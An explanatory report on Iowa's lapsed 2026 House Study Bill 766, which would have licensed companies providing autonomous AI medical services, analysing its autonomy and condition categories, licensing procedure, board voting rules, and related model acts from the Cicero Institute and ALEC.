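# Iowa's House Study Bill 766 and the licensing of fully autonomous AI medical services

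## What the Iowa bill proposed and what became of it

House Study Bill 766 (HSB 766) was a 2026 proposal in the Iowa legislature to license companies that use artificial intelligence to treat patients. The highest grade of license would have allowed a company's AI to diagnose illnesses, order tests and prescribe non-controlled drugs without a human supervising each case. Three legislators recommended the bill in March 2026, but it went no further and lapsed when the legislature adjourned on May 3.

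The Iowa Legislature's 33-page *House Study Bill 766* would have added a new chapter, 153A, to the Iowa Code. It would have licensed companies as "artificial intelligence augmented and autonomous service providers", or AI providers. A new eleven-member board of autonomous medical practice would have overseen them. Each license would have had a level showing how independently the AI could act, from L0 to L3 (fully autonomous). A company's first license would have been provisional, lasting up to two years while the company collected safety data. To start at L3, a company would have had to meet benchmarks that the board modeled on the performance of a reasonably prudent human clinician.

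Much of the interest in the bill comes from two other provisions. The bill would have barred Iowa's other licensing boards from restricting the use of a licensed AI provider's services. It would also have barred health insurers from refusing to pay for a medically necessary service solely because an AI provider delivered it, if they would have paid a human for the same service.

### The law as it stands

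Medical AI falls between two bodies of law. States regulate the practice of medicine by licensing individual people. A physician, nurse or pharmacist earns a license by completing training and passing examinations, and a board for that profession can investigate complaints and suspend or revoke the license. The license also sets a scope of practice, which is the range of clinical acts its holder may perform. Software cannot hold such a license, and companies generally can't either. Many states also forbid the "corporate practice of medicine" to keep business owners from directing a clinician's judgment. HSB 766 would have waived any such prohibition to the extent an AI provider needed to hold its license and bill for its services.

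The federal government regulates medical products through the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews many devices before companies may sell them. A program can be a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing or treating disease. The depth of review depends on the risk. For most devices that need review, the maker shows that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and the FDA "clears" it. For the riskiest devices, the maker must submit evidence, usually from clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective, and the FDA "approves" it. Some software is not regulated as a device, such as certain programs that give a clinician a recommendation along with the reasons for it. FDA clearance lets a company sell a product for a stated use but does not license anyone to practice medicine, so a physician who relies on a cleared program still practices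 under their own license.

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, but Baker Donelson's *AI Governance in Health Care* lists existing laws that already apply to AI in health care, including professional-licensing and medical-device statutes. State legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the consultancy Manatt Health cited in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026), and 33 of them had become law across 22 states by the end of July.

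HSB 766 stood out among these because it would have treated medical AI as the practice of medicine rather than as a product. One class of license would have covered services that had no FDA clearance or approval and relied instead on the state's authority over medical practice. Whether a state can do this by statute is a difficult question of federal law.

### How far the bill got

In the Iowa House, a study bill is a draft that a committee considers before it is formally introduced as a bill. The heading of HSB 766 calls it a proposed Appropriations Committee bill "by Chairperson Mohr" and leaves the House File number blank. If the committee votes for a study bill, it introduces the text as its own bill under a House File number. The full House can debate the bill only after that, and if it passes, it goes to the Senate and then the governor.

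*Iowa House Bill HSB766* (2026), from the legislative tracking service LegiPlex, shows a short action history. On March 18 the draft went to the Appropriations Committee and to a subcommittee of Representatives Sorensen, A. Meyer and Zabner. The subcommittee met on March 24 and recommended passage. News reports that the bill had "advanced" referred to this early step, which sent the draft back to the full committee. That committee had 25 members and was free to ignore the recommendation.

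*IA HSB766* (2026), a page on the tracking service BillTrack50, lists the bill for the Appropriations Committee's meeting a week later, at 1 p.m. on April 1. The Iowa Legislature's *House Journal* (2026) for that day records the committee's votes on three bills, none of them HSB 766. The committee approved a prison infrastructure bill and a teacher scholarship bill, both by 23 to 0, and an education bill by 17 to 6. The journal shows the same three bills arriving in the House with new House File numbers on April 6, when the House next received bills from the committee. Because the journal lists a committee's recommendations but not its discussions, members may have discussed HSB 766 on April 1 and set it aside, but they did not report it out.

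Did it simply run out of time? Probably not, and the reason lies in Iowa's procedure. The legislature holds most bills to deadlines, known as "funnels": a bill that has not cleared a committee by the date is dead for the year. Bills from the Appropriations and Ways and Means committees are exempt. A licensing bill that began in a health committee on March 18 would have come too late, whereas the same text in Appropriations stayed eligible until the session ended. (The bill did have some business there. It would have paid for certain AI services under Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, out of the state's general fund.)

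The committee used that freedom to take up other study bills. According to LegiPlex's *Iowa House Bill HSB772* (2026), one that reached Appropriations on April 7 won a committee vote of 17 to 7 on April 15 and became House File 2771. Another, described in the Iowa Legislature's *Infrastructure Appropriations Bill* (2026), was still in subcommittee on April 29. The committee could therefore have taken up HSB 766 in the month after April 1, since it was handling study bills for most of that time. A lack of support or interest seems a more likely explanation than the legislative calendar, though nobody involved appears to have given a reason in public.

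The draft also cites chapter 159 of the Iowa Code, which concerns the state's agriculture department, in two places where the drafters evidently meant the new chapter 153A. Such errors are easy to fix by amendment and would not have stopped a bill that the committee wanted. LegiPlex lists no companion bill in the Senate, so the House draft was the only version of the proposal.

Legislators adjourned on Sunday, May 3, after a weekend of work on property taxes and the budget (Iowa Public Radio, *Iowa Legislature ends 2026 session with a last-minute deal on property taxes*, 2026). They finished 12 days past the session's target date, according to the Iowa magazine Little Village (2026). This was the last regular session of that General Assembly, and Iowa bills do not carry over to a new one, so anyone who wants to revive the proposal in 2027 will have to introduce it again.

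### Who took a side

According to Iowa Public Radio's *House bill would expand AI use in health care* (2026), the only speaker in favor of the bill at the subcommittee meeting was a lobbyist for the Cicero Institute, the conservative think tank whose model legislation was the basis for the bill. The lobbyist argued that autonomous AI could help close gaps in care in underserved areas. Dennis Tibben, a lobbyist for the Iowa Independent Physician Group, spoke against the bill. Tibben wanted a trained human as a safety check and said the existing professional boards already have regulations that evolve along with medicine.

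Iowa requires lobbyists to declare their clients' positions on bills, and the Iowa Legislature's *Lobbyist Declarations* (2026) for the afternoon before the meeting add five organizations. The Iowa Primary Care Association registered against the bill. Four others registered as undecided:

- the Iowa Association of Rural Health Clinics
- the Iowa Nurse Practitioners Society
- the Iowa chapter of the National Association of Pediatric Nurse Practitioners
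- the Iowa affiliate of the American College of Nurse-Midwives

These filings all come from one afternoon and don't include everyone with an interest in the bill. "Undecided" is also weak evidence of a group's views, since lobbyists often file it to show that a client is watching a bill. The same two lobbyists filed for all four undecided groups within the same minute, so the four entries probably reflect one decision to wait and see.

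Even so, the list shows no sign that clinics serving patients with poor access to care wanted the bill, although better access was its main selling point. On the eve of the hearing, the Iowa Primary Care Association, which represents community health centers that serve patients who have trouble getting care elsewhere, opposed it. The rural clinics' group was undecided, though its members work in the places where the Cicero lobbyist expected AI to help most. These positions don't show that autonomous AI would fail the clinics' patients, and clinics may see an AI provider as a competitor as well as a risk.

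The Iowa Medical Society, the state's general association of physicians, does not appear among that afternoon's filings, so it can't be counted on either side. It did campaign for another bill that touched on AI, House File 2635, which deals with how health insurers review and authorize care, including their use of AI. The society called that bill a top legislative priority in a statement carried by the River Cities' Reader (2026), and the governor signed it on May 13, according to LegiList's *HF 2635* (2026). Iowa's legislators were therefore willing to pass a law on AI in health care in 2026, but the one they passed set rules for insurers and had the support of organized physicians.

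### The model act and its travels

The Cicero Institute, founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, writes model bills for state legislatures. It first published its AI bill in January 2026 as the AI Medical Services Act. In an accompanying memo, *Unleashing Clinical AI* (2026), the institute argued that states should stop regulating clinical AI as a static "product" and license it as a "clinical practice". The memo openly states that this would give investors legal certainty and let startups enter the market without waiting years for federal device clearance.

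The summary attached to the Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026) also argues that AI could gain acceptance as telemedicine, nurse practitioners and physician assistants did, through supervised practice and gradual improvement. The comparison is fair up to a point, but none of the three required a state to license a company's software as the clinician. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants are people whom a board can license individually, and telemedicine is a way for licensed people to reach patients.

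Iowa was the first of two states to consider the text that spring. On March 25, a day after the Iowa subcommittee met, the Ways and Means Committee of the Idaho House introduced House Bill 945. The summary in BillTrack50's *ID H0945* (2026) describes the same scheme, with a board of autonomous medical practice, licenses graded by autonomy, and a trial period under a provisional license. The last action listed there is a House Business Committee meeting on March 27. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) confirms that neither state's version passed.

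The text then reached the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group of mostly conservative state legislators and private-sector members that circulates model bills. As of late June 2026, ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act* was a draft submitted by a member. A task force debates and votes on such drafts, which become official ALEC policy only if the legislators on the board of directors approve them. A draft's appearance on ALEC's website therefore does not mean that ALEC endorses it.

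Iowa's board would have granted and revoked licenses itself. The ALEC draft gives that authority to the director of the state's licensing division, advised by a nine-member board whose members the governor can remove at any time. The board's one real power is over rules that materially restrict what AI providers may do, which need the votes of two-thirds of its members, as they would have in Iowa. That means eight of eleven votes in Iowa and six of nine in the ALEC draft, so four members can block a restriction under either text. Both texts also reserve four seats for experts in fields such as health technology, AI, administration and patient safety. Those four would not necessarily favor the industry, but if they did, the clinicians and the public member could not outvote them on a restriction.

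By July the Cicero Institute had renamed its own model bill the AI Clinical Services Act and changed its pitch. The institute's *AI Clinical Services Act memo* (2026) first cites the scarcity of specialists in rural areas and the cost of care. It then argues that licensing would improve safety by bringing AI under regulation, since consumer health apps now operate with no oversight. Version 2.0 of *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), which followed on August 17, starts from the premise that AI will enter health care whatever legislatures do. It concludes that the choice is between licensed and unlicensed use, though opponents can accept the premise and still reject this particular license.

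Version 2.1 came out on September 25. According to Nonalgorithmic, it keeps the main features of the Iowa bill, including the two-year provisional license and the bar on interference by other boards, and has a governor-appointed advisory board like the one in the ALEC draft. The American Medical Association (AMA) published its own framework for clinical AI on October 13. The framework also uses the term "licensure", but a footnote defines it as permission for an AI system to work in a defined clinical capacity, "not licensure to practice medicine". Nonalgorithmic sees the real disagreement as whether to license a function that an AI system performs, as the AMA proposes, or a provider, as the model act would. Both ideas are likely to come before more legislatures in 2027, and lobbyists are already organizing campaigns across several states.

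## What counts as fully autonomous AI

HSB 766 would have sorted medical AI into four kinds, according to how much of a clinical decision each leaves to a human, and patients' conditions by how urgent and how long-lasting they are. Whether a company needed a license would have depended on both classifications, except that fully autonomous AI would always have needed one. The bill defines fully autonomous AI more narrowly than the term suggests, which is AI that no human oversees at all.

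### The four kinds

The definitions in the Iowa Legislature's text, from least to most independent, are these:

- Informational AI gives a user aggregated data, literature or administrative information but doesn't suggest a specific clinical action. A program that finds the current asthma guideline would be an example.
- Advisory AI analyzes data about a particular patient and suggests possible diagnoses, risk levels or treatments. Its suggestions go to a clinician or directly to a user, who is supposed to weigh them and decide what to do.
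- Supervised autonomous AI produces a diagnosis or treatment plan and also carries it out, under the supervision of a licensed human who can intervene.
- Fully autonomous AI may diagnose, treat, triage (decide how urgently someone needs care) or prescribe independently, without the need for human supervision or intervention "for each distinct case".

The original model act, the Cicero Institute's *The AI Medical Services Act*, gives each kind a one-word label: inform, suggest, collaborate and act.

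These categories describe how software is used, so one language model could move between them as it looked up a guideline, suggested a diagnosis and wrote a prescription. The bill doesn't define "artificial intelligence". It covers any "software system, algorithmic model, or automated service" that influences the care of a specific patient, so a simple program that follows fixed rules might count. The functions in the definition of fully autonomous AI are joined by "or", so one is enough. A program that only diagnosed a single eye disease, with no clinician involved, would qualify.

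The bill defines fully autonomous AI as AI "authorized" to act independently, but doesn't say who does the authorizing. If the authority comes from the board's license, the rule is circular, because an unlicensed company's AI would not be authorized, so it would not count as fully autonomous and would not need the license. A court would probably avoid that result by reading "authorized" to mean that the company had set the system up to act by itself.

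### "For each distinct case"

Iowa Public Radio left these four words out when it paraphrased the definition, which makes the bill seem to allow AI clinics with no human oversight. But the bill would have required a company at L3 to name a medical director, a physician who oversees its safety protocols and its rules for passing patients to humans. It would also have let the board audit the company's algorithms and prescribing patterns, and required the company to report on its safety every year.

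L3 would have removed the human decision about the individual patient. Someone could have described their symptoms, received a diagnosis and picked up medication at a pharmacy without any clinician considering whether the diagnosis was right. L3 patients would have had to acknowledge a notice describing this as care without "routine human clinical oversight".

Medicine already provides some care without a physician deciding about each patient. Under a standing order, for example, a physician signs a general instruction, and nurses then give flu shots to everyone who meets its criteria. But a nurse still sees each patient and may notice that something is wrong, whereas at L3 no human would need to see the patient.

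The definition also refers to the "necessity" of supervision, so an AI could still count as fully autonomous if a company added human review. For example, if the company's physicians read every tenth chart at the end of the week, the AI would still qualify because it wouldn't have to wait for them before acting.

Fully autonomous AI is harder to distinguish from supervised AI, because the bill never defines "supervision". Patients of a supervised system would have been notified of their right to request a human review of the AI's decision, which might cost them extra money or time. That right would be of little use if a human already reviewed every decision, so the drafters seem to have expected some supervised AI to act without review. Suppose one physician watches a screen that lists 200 patients and can stop any prescription on it. That physician "retains the ability to intervene", as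 the definition requires, but may never have thought about most of the patients. If this counts as supervision, the difference is that fully autonomous AI doesn't need a clinician on duty who could step in. The bill told the board to develop frameworks for supervision agreements, so the board could have required more of supervisors than this reading does.

The bill also doesn't define "case." Software might adjust a patient's insulin several times a day, with a physician reviewing the results each month. The software would be fully autonomous if every dose is a case, but not if the patient is the case, because the physician's monthly review would then count as human supervision.

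### Conditions and the license grid

The bill defines five categories of condition, and they measure different things:

- Preventive care aims to lower the risk of disease or maintain health, and is generally low-risk. (The bill defines "preventive" as a type of service but then speaks of "preventive conditions", which is a little confusing.)
- A chronic condition persists or recurs and needs ongoing management.
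- A noncritical condition is one in which a delay in diagnosis or treatment would not reasonably be expected to cause serious harm. It can be acute, meaning new and usually short-lived, or it can be chronic and stable.
- A critical condition threatens a vital organ, or is likely to kill the patient or do severe and lasting damage unless advanced care comes quickly.
- A time-sensitive condition is one in which treatment depends on speed, and delay is likely to bring rapid decline, lasting illness or death.

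"Chronic" refers to duration, "critical" to severity and "preventive" to purpose, so a single patient can fit several categories. Section 153A.7 combines the categories into three groups and sets the license rule for each. The table below adds a fourth group, acute and noncritical conditions, which the section doesn't name.

| Condition | Informational | Advisory | Supervised autonomous | Fully autonomous |
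|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt, or L2 if the service includes orders for drugs, tests or devices | L3 |
| Chronic and noncritical | Exempt | Exempt | L2 | L3 |
| Critical and time-sensitive | Exempt | L1 if it substitutes for clinical judgment, otherwise exempt | L2 | L3 |
| Acute and noncritical | Exempt | Exempt | Neither licensed nor exempt | L3 |

The codes in the table are the autonomy modifiers that would have appeared on each license. L1 is for advisory AI in critical or time-sensitive conditions, L2 is for supervised autonomous AI, and L3 is for fully autonomous AI. L0 is for a company whose AI is exempt but that wants a license anyway so it can bill for its services or enter into practice agreements with clinicians.

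In the memo that introduced the model act, the Cicero Institute calls this a "dual-axis approach" that keeps oversight proportionate to risk. For fully autonomous AI, though, only one axis affects the level. Every entry in the last column is L3, so an AI that renewed allergy tablets would have been at the same level as one that managed septic shock. Other parts of the bill would have dealt with the difference, by requiring a company's AI to stay within the use it had described to the board and by allowing the board to limit a license to particular diseases.

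Medical device regulators have a grid that always classifies software by both its function and the seriousness of the patient's situation. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum proposed it in 2014 (IMDRF, 2025). According to the FDA's *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device*, software that treats or diagnoses falls in category IV, the highest, if the patient's situation is critical, category III if it is serious, and category II if it is not serious.

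### Four cases

A user tells a chatbot that they are 58 and have had a tight chest since lunch, and it lists possible causes. The chatbot is advisory because it uses this person's details; if it only displayed a general article on chest pain, it would be informational. Since one possible cause is a heart attack, the condition may well be critical and time-sensitive. The company would then need an L1 license if it intended the list to substitute for independent clinical judgment, if it represented the list as a substitute, or if people reasonably relied on it as one. A disclaimer such as "this is not medical advice" helps the company on the first two tests but can't stop people from relying on the list. A user at home also usually has no clinical judgment for the chatbot to inform. If the chatbot also said that this could wait until Monday, it would arguably be triaging a patient by itself,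 which would make it L3.

The L1 rule is also hard to reconcile with the definition of advisory AI, which covers only output "intended to inform but not substitute for" clinical judgment. A company that openly intended its product to replace that judgment would not be running advisory AI. L1 therefore seems mainly for products that people rely on more heavily than their makers intended.

The grid works best for refills of blood-pressure medicine. High blood pressure is chronic and, in a stable patient, noncritical. Software that suggests a renewal to a physician is exempt. The company needs an L2 license if the AI issues the renewal under a clinician's supervision, and an L3 license if the AI issues it alone. The usual drugs are not controlled substances, so both licenses would have allowed the prescription. If the patient reported a dangerously high reading and a severe headache, the condition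 would move to the critical row, but the required license would stay the same. It would then matter whether the approved use covered such a patient or required the AI to pass them to a human.

Physicians often prescribe statins, which lower cholesterol, to prevent heart trouble in people who have never had it. An AI that calculates someone's risk and suggests a statin is exempt. A supervised AI that orders one needs an L2 license, because the exemption for supervised preventive care doesn't cover orders for drugs, tests or devices. If a supervised AI instead gave the same person a diet and exercise plan, the need for a license would depend on how the service was described. It would be exempt as preventive care but would need a license as treatment for chronic high cholesterol. Both descriptions are reasonable, and a company would have a reason to prefer the first.

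In the last case, a supervised AI takes the history of a patient with a simple bladder infection and prescribes an antibiotic, while a physician stands by and can stop it. The infection is acute and, in an otherwise healthy adult, normally noncritical. Since it is also not chronic and the care is not preventive, nothing in section 153A.7 requires a license for this service, but none of the exemptions covers it either.

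### The gap for acute, noncritical conditions

The same would be true of supervised AI that treated a sore throat, a mild rash or a sprained ankle. Such complaints make up much of primary care, so this is a large gap in the scheme.

A company in the gap would not have broken the ban on unlicensed practice, which applies only to services that require a license. It also could not have applied for a voluntary L0 license, which is open only to exempt systems. Without a license, it would have had no authority under the new chapter to issue prescriptions and no protection from Iowa's other licensing boards. The bill's rules on insurance and disclosure would not have applied to it. A physician would probably have had to sign each prescription under their own license, as now.

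A company that wanted its AI to treat bladder infections with no physician involved could have applied for an L3 license if it met the safety benchmarks. Read literally, the bill offered no license to a more cautious company that kept a physician in charge. The board might still have issued that company an L2 license, because the bill's description of L2 mentions supervised AI without limiting it to any condition. A company that already held an L2 license for chronic conditions might also have argued that it covered bladder infections, since the chapter didn't expressly prohibit them. Both arguments depend on a generous reading of the text.

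The gap comes from a slash in the January model act, which requires a license for supervised AI in "Chronic/Non-Critical" conditions. The phrase could mean conditions that are both chronic and noncritical or conditions that are either. Iowa's drafters wrote "both chronic and noncritical". The Cicero Institute's own memo supports that reading, since it describes the category as persistent conditions in which delay doesn't threaten life. The institute kept that explanation in its later memo under the act's new name. But the model act's definition of a noncritical condition expressly includes acute ones, so Iowa's wording left acute noncritical conditions without a category of their own.

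Later versions mostly fix this problem. The draft ALEC posted in June requires a license for supervised AI in "chronic and/or non-critical" conditions, and the Cicero Institute's version 2.0 uses the same wording. Both also list critical and time-sensitive conditions separately, whereas Iowa's bill covered only conditions that were both. The summary table in version 2.0 still has the old slash. The device regulators' grid never had this problem because it ranks every condition by seriousness alone, regardless of how long it lasts.

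### How the AMA classifies the same software

The AMA maintains the Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the set of codes that American clinicians use to bill insurers. *CPT Appendix S*, which the AMA's editorial panel revised in May 2026, sorts AI services into three categories. Assistive software picks out relevant data for a physician to interpret. Augmentative software produces a new measure, such as a risk score, but draws no conclusion from it. Autonomous software interprets the data and reaches conclusions without a physician taking part at the time.

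The AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures* (2025), the earlier edition, gives an example of each category. A program that assesses heart risk from an electrocardiogram is assistive, one that estimates blood flow in the coronary arteries is augmentative, and one that reads images of the retina is autonomous.

The AMA then divides autonomous software into three levels, which compare with the bill's kinds roughly as follows.

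| AMA level | What the software does | What the physician does | Nearest kind in HSB 766 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous, Level I | Recommends a diagnosis or treatment | Accepts or rejects it | Advisory |
| Autonomous, Level II | Prepares an action and allows time to object | Can stop it before it takes effect | Supervised autonomous |
| Autonomous, Level III | Starts treatment automatically | Reviews progress and can intervene | Supervised autonomous, sometimes fully autonomous |

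"Autonomous" therefore means much less in a billing code than in the bill. The AMA can label software autonomous even when a physician still makes every treatment decision. This difference matters because someone could easily cite the billing codes as a precedent for L3. The AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* reports that the panel has accepted 43 codes classified under this scheme, up from one AI code in 2021. But that total covers all three categories, and even the autonomous codes describe services that physicians use.

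Level III comes closest to fully autonomous AI. The AMA wants physicians to oversee such software "typically over multiple interventions", to check whether treatment is meeting its goals. That would suit the insulin software described earlier, where nobody approves each dose. The physician still follows the individual patient, and Richard Frank, a physician who helped develop the AMA's scheme, says in the AMA's *CPT codes offer the language to report AI-enabled health services* that autonomous devices will remain under the judgment of a physician deciding for their own patient. L3 would have dropped that requirement, and a company's medical director would only have had to oversee the service as a whole.

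The January model act describes informational AI as "assistive" and advisory AI as "augmentative" to align the two schemes, but they match poorly. For example, the AMA's assistive electrocardiogram program assesses an individual patient's risk, which would make it advisory under the bill. Iowa's bill left these labels out. The two schemes could still have been used together in insurers' billing systems, because the bill let the insurance commissioner use CPT codes with a tag to show that an AI had delivered the service.

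### Knowing the category before the diagnosis

To use the grid, a company has to know what sort of condition its AI is dealing with, but often the AI's job is to find that out. Chest pain may be heartburn or a heart attack, and what looks like a bladder infection may already have spread to the kidneys. The category depends on the diagnosis, yet the company has to hold the right license before the first patient arrives.

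The model act's categories depend on how the patient presents and on the information "reasonably available at the time of the service", not on the eventual diagnosis. A company that reasonably relied on that information would not break the rules merely because someone later reclassified the condition. This is fair to companies and close to how the law treats physicians, who also have to act before they are certain. It also suggests that a company should classify cases by the patient's complaint. Unexplained chest pain would count as critical and time-sensitive until something showed otherwise, so the maker of a chest-pain chatbot should plan for the strictest requirements.

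Iowa's drafters left out that general rule, but parts of it remain in individual definitions. For example, a condition is noncritical if it appears so based on "reasonable clinical judgment and available clinical information". The definition of a critical condition has no such wording, so a company whose AI mistook a heart attack for heartburn could have faced a dispute over which definition applied.

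The full rule settles only the legal question of hindsight. The information available depends partly on what the AI asks, and a system that never asked about fever or back pain would have less reason to suspect a kidney infection. At L3 there is also no clinician to decide the category using "reasonable clinical judgment", so the AI itself would have to judge whether a patient fell within its approved use. A patient it wrongly judged to be routine might never reach a human. The bill partly accounts for this danger by including "inappropriate triage or failure to escalate care" in its definition of an adverse event. The company would have had to report such events to the board, but only as part of its annual performance report.

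## How a company would get and keep a license

Suppose a company wanted its AI to renew and adjust blood-pressure medicine for patients in Iowa. If no clinician was involved, the company would have needed an L3 license before the AI treated anyone. The board would usually have had three to five months to decide, and an approved company would then have worked under a provisional license for up to two years.

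### The application

The Iowa Legislature's text lists what the company would have had to send the board:

- proof of malpractice insurance and a surety bond of at least $50,000
- fingerprints for a federal criminal check on its medical director, its official contact with the board, anyone who owned 10 percent or more of it and anyone who treated patients unsupervised on its behalf
- a statement of whether its activities counted as research on human subjects
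- a continuity plan naming who would receive patients' data if the company failed or lost its license

None of these documents shows whether the AI can manage high blood pressure. A company would have had to provide that evidence under a separate section, which required it to meet the board's safety benchmarks before starting at L3. The board could also have made a rule requiring applicants to submit test results. Until it did, a company could have submitted everything on the list without revealing how often its AI chose the wrong dose.

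The omission matters because of the deadlines. The board would have had 30 days to tell the company in writing that something was missing, and the company would have had 10 days to supply it. If the board sent no notice, the application would have counted as complete, and the board could not later have refused it solely for lack of information it had never requested. This would have prevented officials from stalling an application with repeated requests for documents. But if the board's staff had forgotten to ask how the AI performed in people with kidney disease, who need closer monitoring on some blood-pressure drugs, the board could not have refused the license just because those results were missing. It could still have kept such patients out of the service at first.

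The board would have had 90 days to decide after receiving a complete application. If it asked for a missing document on day 30 and received it on day 40, the deadline would have been day 130. The board could have taken another 30 days, for a total of 120, if its ethicist found that the company's data collection was research that needed a full review by an ethics committee, known as an institutional review board. The state's own committee would have had 30 days to finish, but the company could have chosen an outside committee, for which the bill set no deadline. Since the company needed the committee's approval before it could get a license, a slow review could have outlasted the board's deadline.

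### If the board missed its deadline

A company that had heard nothing by the deadline could have attested, under penalty of perjury, that it met the minimum requirements for a provisional license, and the board would then have had to issue one. This default license would have lasted 90 days or until the board made its decision, whichever came first. In its summary of the January model act, the Cicero Institute calls the deadlines a "shot clock" meant to prevent "bureaucratic pocket vetoes", in which an agency rejects an application by never deciding on it.

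A new board could easily have been late deciding applications. It only had to meet quarterly, so an application might have been considered at only one scheduled meeting, and the board would have needed at least six members present to vote. An executive director would have helped by processing applications between meetings.

The bill is best read as requiring a company that used this route to start at L3 to swear that it met the benchmarks, because the sworn statement had to cover "safety" requirements and a company's first L3 license is always provisional. A company that knew it fell short would therefore have risked prosecution. But the state would not have checked the claim first, so a company that honestly but wrongly believed it met the benchmarks could have started at L3 without committing perjury. The default license would also have started with no limits on patient numbers or conditions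 unless the board had already set some.

The risk would have been greatest in the scheme's first months. The bill gave the insurance commissioner 180 days to write rules on coverage but set no date for the safety benchmarks, and it didn't make L3 applicants wait for them. The board could have refused early applications on the ground that nobody could qualify yet. If the board had done nothing, a company could truthfully have sworn that it met every requirement then in force. One sentence excluding L3 from the default license would have closed this gap, but neither the bill nor the Cicero Institute's version 2.0 includes one.

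### The provisional period

The provisional license would have let the board watch the AI treat real patients before the company got a full license. After two years, the board would have had to grant the full license if it found that the company had met the benchmarks. The board and the company could also have agreed to a temporary extension to collect more data. If the company fell short and refused an extension, its provisional license would presumably have expired, but the bill doesn't cover that case.

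A company could also have asked for a full license early, and the board could have granted it if the company had clearly shown that it met the benchmarks. The bill set no minimum number of months or patients. An L3 company would already have met benchmarks to get its provisional license, so it could have asked for a full one almost at once unless the board wrote tougher benchmarks for that stage. The company might have preferred to wait, though, because a cap on some malpractice damages applied only to provisional licensees.

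A company with less evidence could have started at L2, with a clinician supervising, and used the results to petition for L3. This path was optional under the bill, but it looks like the most sensible one for a new product because the clinician could still step in while the company collected its evidence.

The board could have put limits on either kind of license. For the blood-pressure service, it might have allowed 500 patients in three counties, excluded people with kidney disease and required a physician to confirm the first 200 prescriptions. Limits like these would have kept a common fault from affecting thousands of people, though 500 patients are too few to reveal a rare one.

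### Patients outside the limits

Another clause would have let the company treat certain patients whatever limits the board had set. The patient had to give informed consent, and a physician had to confirm, by referral or attestation, that at least one of these was true of the patient:

- They lived in a shortage area.
- They had a severe and life-threatening condition, or more than one chronic condition.
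- They were likely to die within six months.
- They had a condition or disability that causes irreversible illness or would probably reduce their daily function substantially.
- They were at high risk of something the AI was designed to detect or treat.
- They could not see a suitable human clinician within a reasonable time.

The model act calls this a "right to try", the name also used for laws that let dying patients take unapproved drugs. The Iowa clause covers far more people than those laws do. A patient with both high blood pressure and kidney disease has two chronic conditions, so the clause would have overridden the board's exclusion of these patients in the example above. It would also have lifted the requirement for a physician to confirm their prescriptions. The company would still have had to keep to the uses it had described to the board, which might have excluded these patients,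 depending on what it had written.

The problem comes from Iowa's wording, which overrides "any restrictions". The clause in the Cicero Institute's January text overrides only "geographic, volume, or site-specific restrictions", so it would have left both the exclusion and the physician's check in place. Version 2.0 keeps the narrower wording.

The physician's signature would have been a weak safeguard. It would have confirmed that the patient met one of the criteria, not that the AI suited the patient, and the bill did not bar the company's own medical director from signing. The last criterion is also a little odd, since a patient who can't get to see a clinician would still have needed a physician's signature.

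### Companies licensed in other states

The board would have had to license any company with a current, unrestricted authorization to provide substantially similar services in another state. It generally could not have asked such a company to prove that it met Iowa's initial requirements, but it could have attached reasonable conditions to the license. It could have refused if the company was facing discipline in the other state, if the company wanted to do more in Iowa than in that state, or if that state's system was "materially less protective of patient safety".

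If the first state to license a blood-pressure AI had set a low benchmark, the company could have brought that license to Iowa. To reject it, the board would have had to find fault with the other state's whole framework, which is harder than faulting one product. The clause would have had little effect at first because Idaho's version of the act also failed, but it would have had a large effect if many states had adopted the model.

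A company in good standing in a similar testing program elsewhere could also have applied for a license by reciprocity. A company with FDA clearance for the same use would automatically have been eligible for a separate class of license.

### Keeping the license

To renew its license, a company would have had to submit an annual report showing that its AI still met the benchmarks in force when the company was last licensed. This would have delayed the effect of any higher benchmark on companies that already had licenses. If a company renewed every January and the board raised a benchmark in March, the next January's report would use the old benchmark. The company would not have to meet the new one until the January after that, 22 months after the change.

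The company would also have had to keep an unalterable copy of each version of its AI for two years, so that the board could examine the logic behind a particular patient's treatment. The copy had to include the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine its output. A company that builds its service on another firm's language model usually can't see those weights, so it could not have complied. Version 2.0 exempts such components, which would let the company comply but leave the board unable to examine the part of the system that may do most of the reasoning.

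If the data showed that safety was getting worse, the board could have suspended the license. It could also have investigated complaints, demanded documents, put a company on probation or revoked its license. The company could have contested any of these penalties in a formal hearing.

Fines could have reached $1,000 per violation per day. The bill doesn't define a violation, so the total would have depended heavily on how the board counted them. A report that was 30 days late, counted as one violation, would have cost at most $30,000. A well-funded company would have worried much more about losing its license than about a fine of that size. But if the company had treated 200 patients outside the terms of its license for 30 days, and each patient counted as a separate violation, the maximum would have been $6 million.

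### The board and its votes

The board would have had a physician, a pharmacist, a nurse, a psychologist, a hospital representative, a health care ethicist, a member of the public and four at-large experts in technology and related fields. The number of votes needed for a decision would have depended on whether the decision restricted AI providers in general.

| Decision | Voting rule | Fewest votes that could pass it |
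|---|---|---|
| Grant, refuse or suspend one company's license | Majority of those present, with at least six present | 4 |
| Limit one company's patients, counties or conditions | Same | 4 |
| Repeal a rule that restricts AI providers | Same | 4 |
| Adopt a rule that materially restricts AI providers or their entry to the market | Two-thirds of all voting members, plus written findings | 8 |

Any four members, such as the at-large ones, could have blocked a restrictive rule by voting against it or by not attending. At a poorly attended meeting, four members could also have granted an L3 license or repealed a restriction that eight of their colleagues had adopted.

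The written findings had to present substantial evidence of a risk to patients and show that the rule was the least restrictive way to address it. This put the burden of proof on the regulator, a point Nonalgorithmic makes about the later model act. Iowa's drafters softened the original in one respect by leaving out its presumption that AI services are authorized unless someone identifies a specific risk and backs it with data.

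The board could have avoided the eight-vote requirement by restricting companies one at a time, which took an ordinary vote and no findings. But if it had put the same condition on every license, a company could have argued that the condition was really a rule.

### Would a safety benchmark need eight votes?

The L3 benchmarks would have been rules, because the bill directed the board to adopt them through rulemaking. A benchmark is meant to keep unsafe products out, so it seems to be a "material barrier to market entry". On this reading, the board would have needed eight votes and written findings to adopt one.

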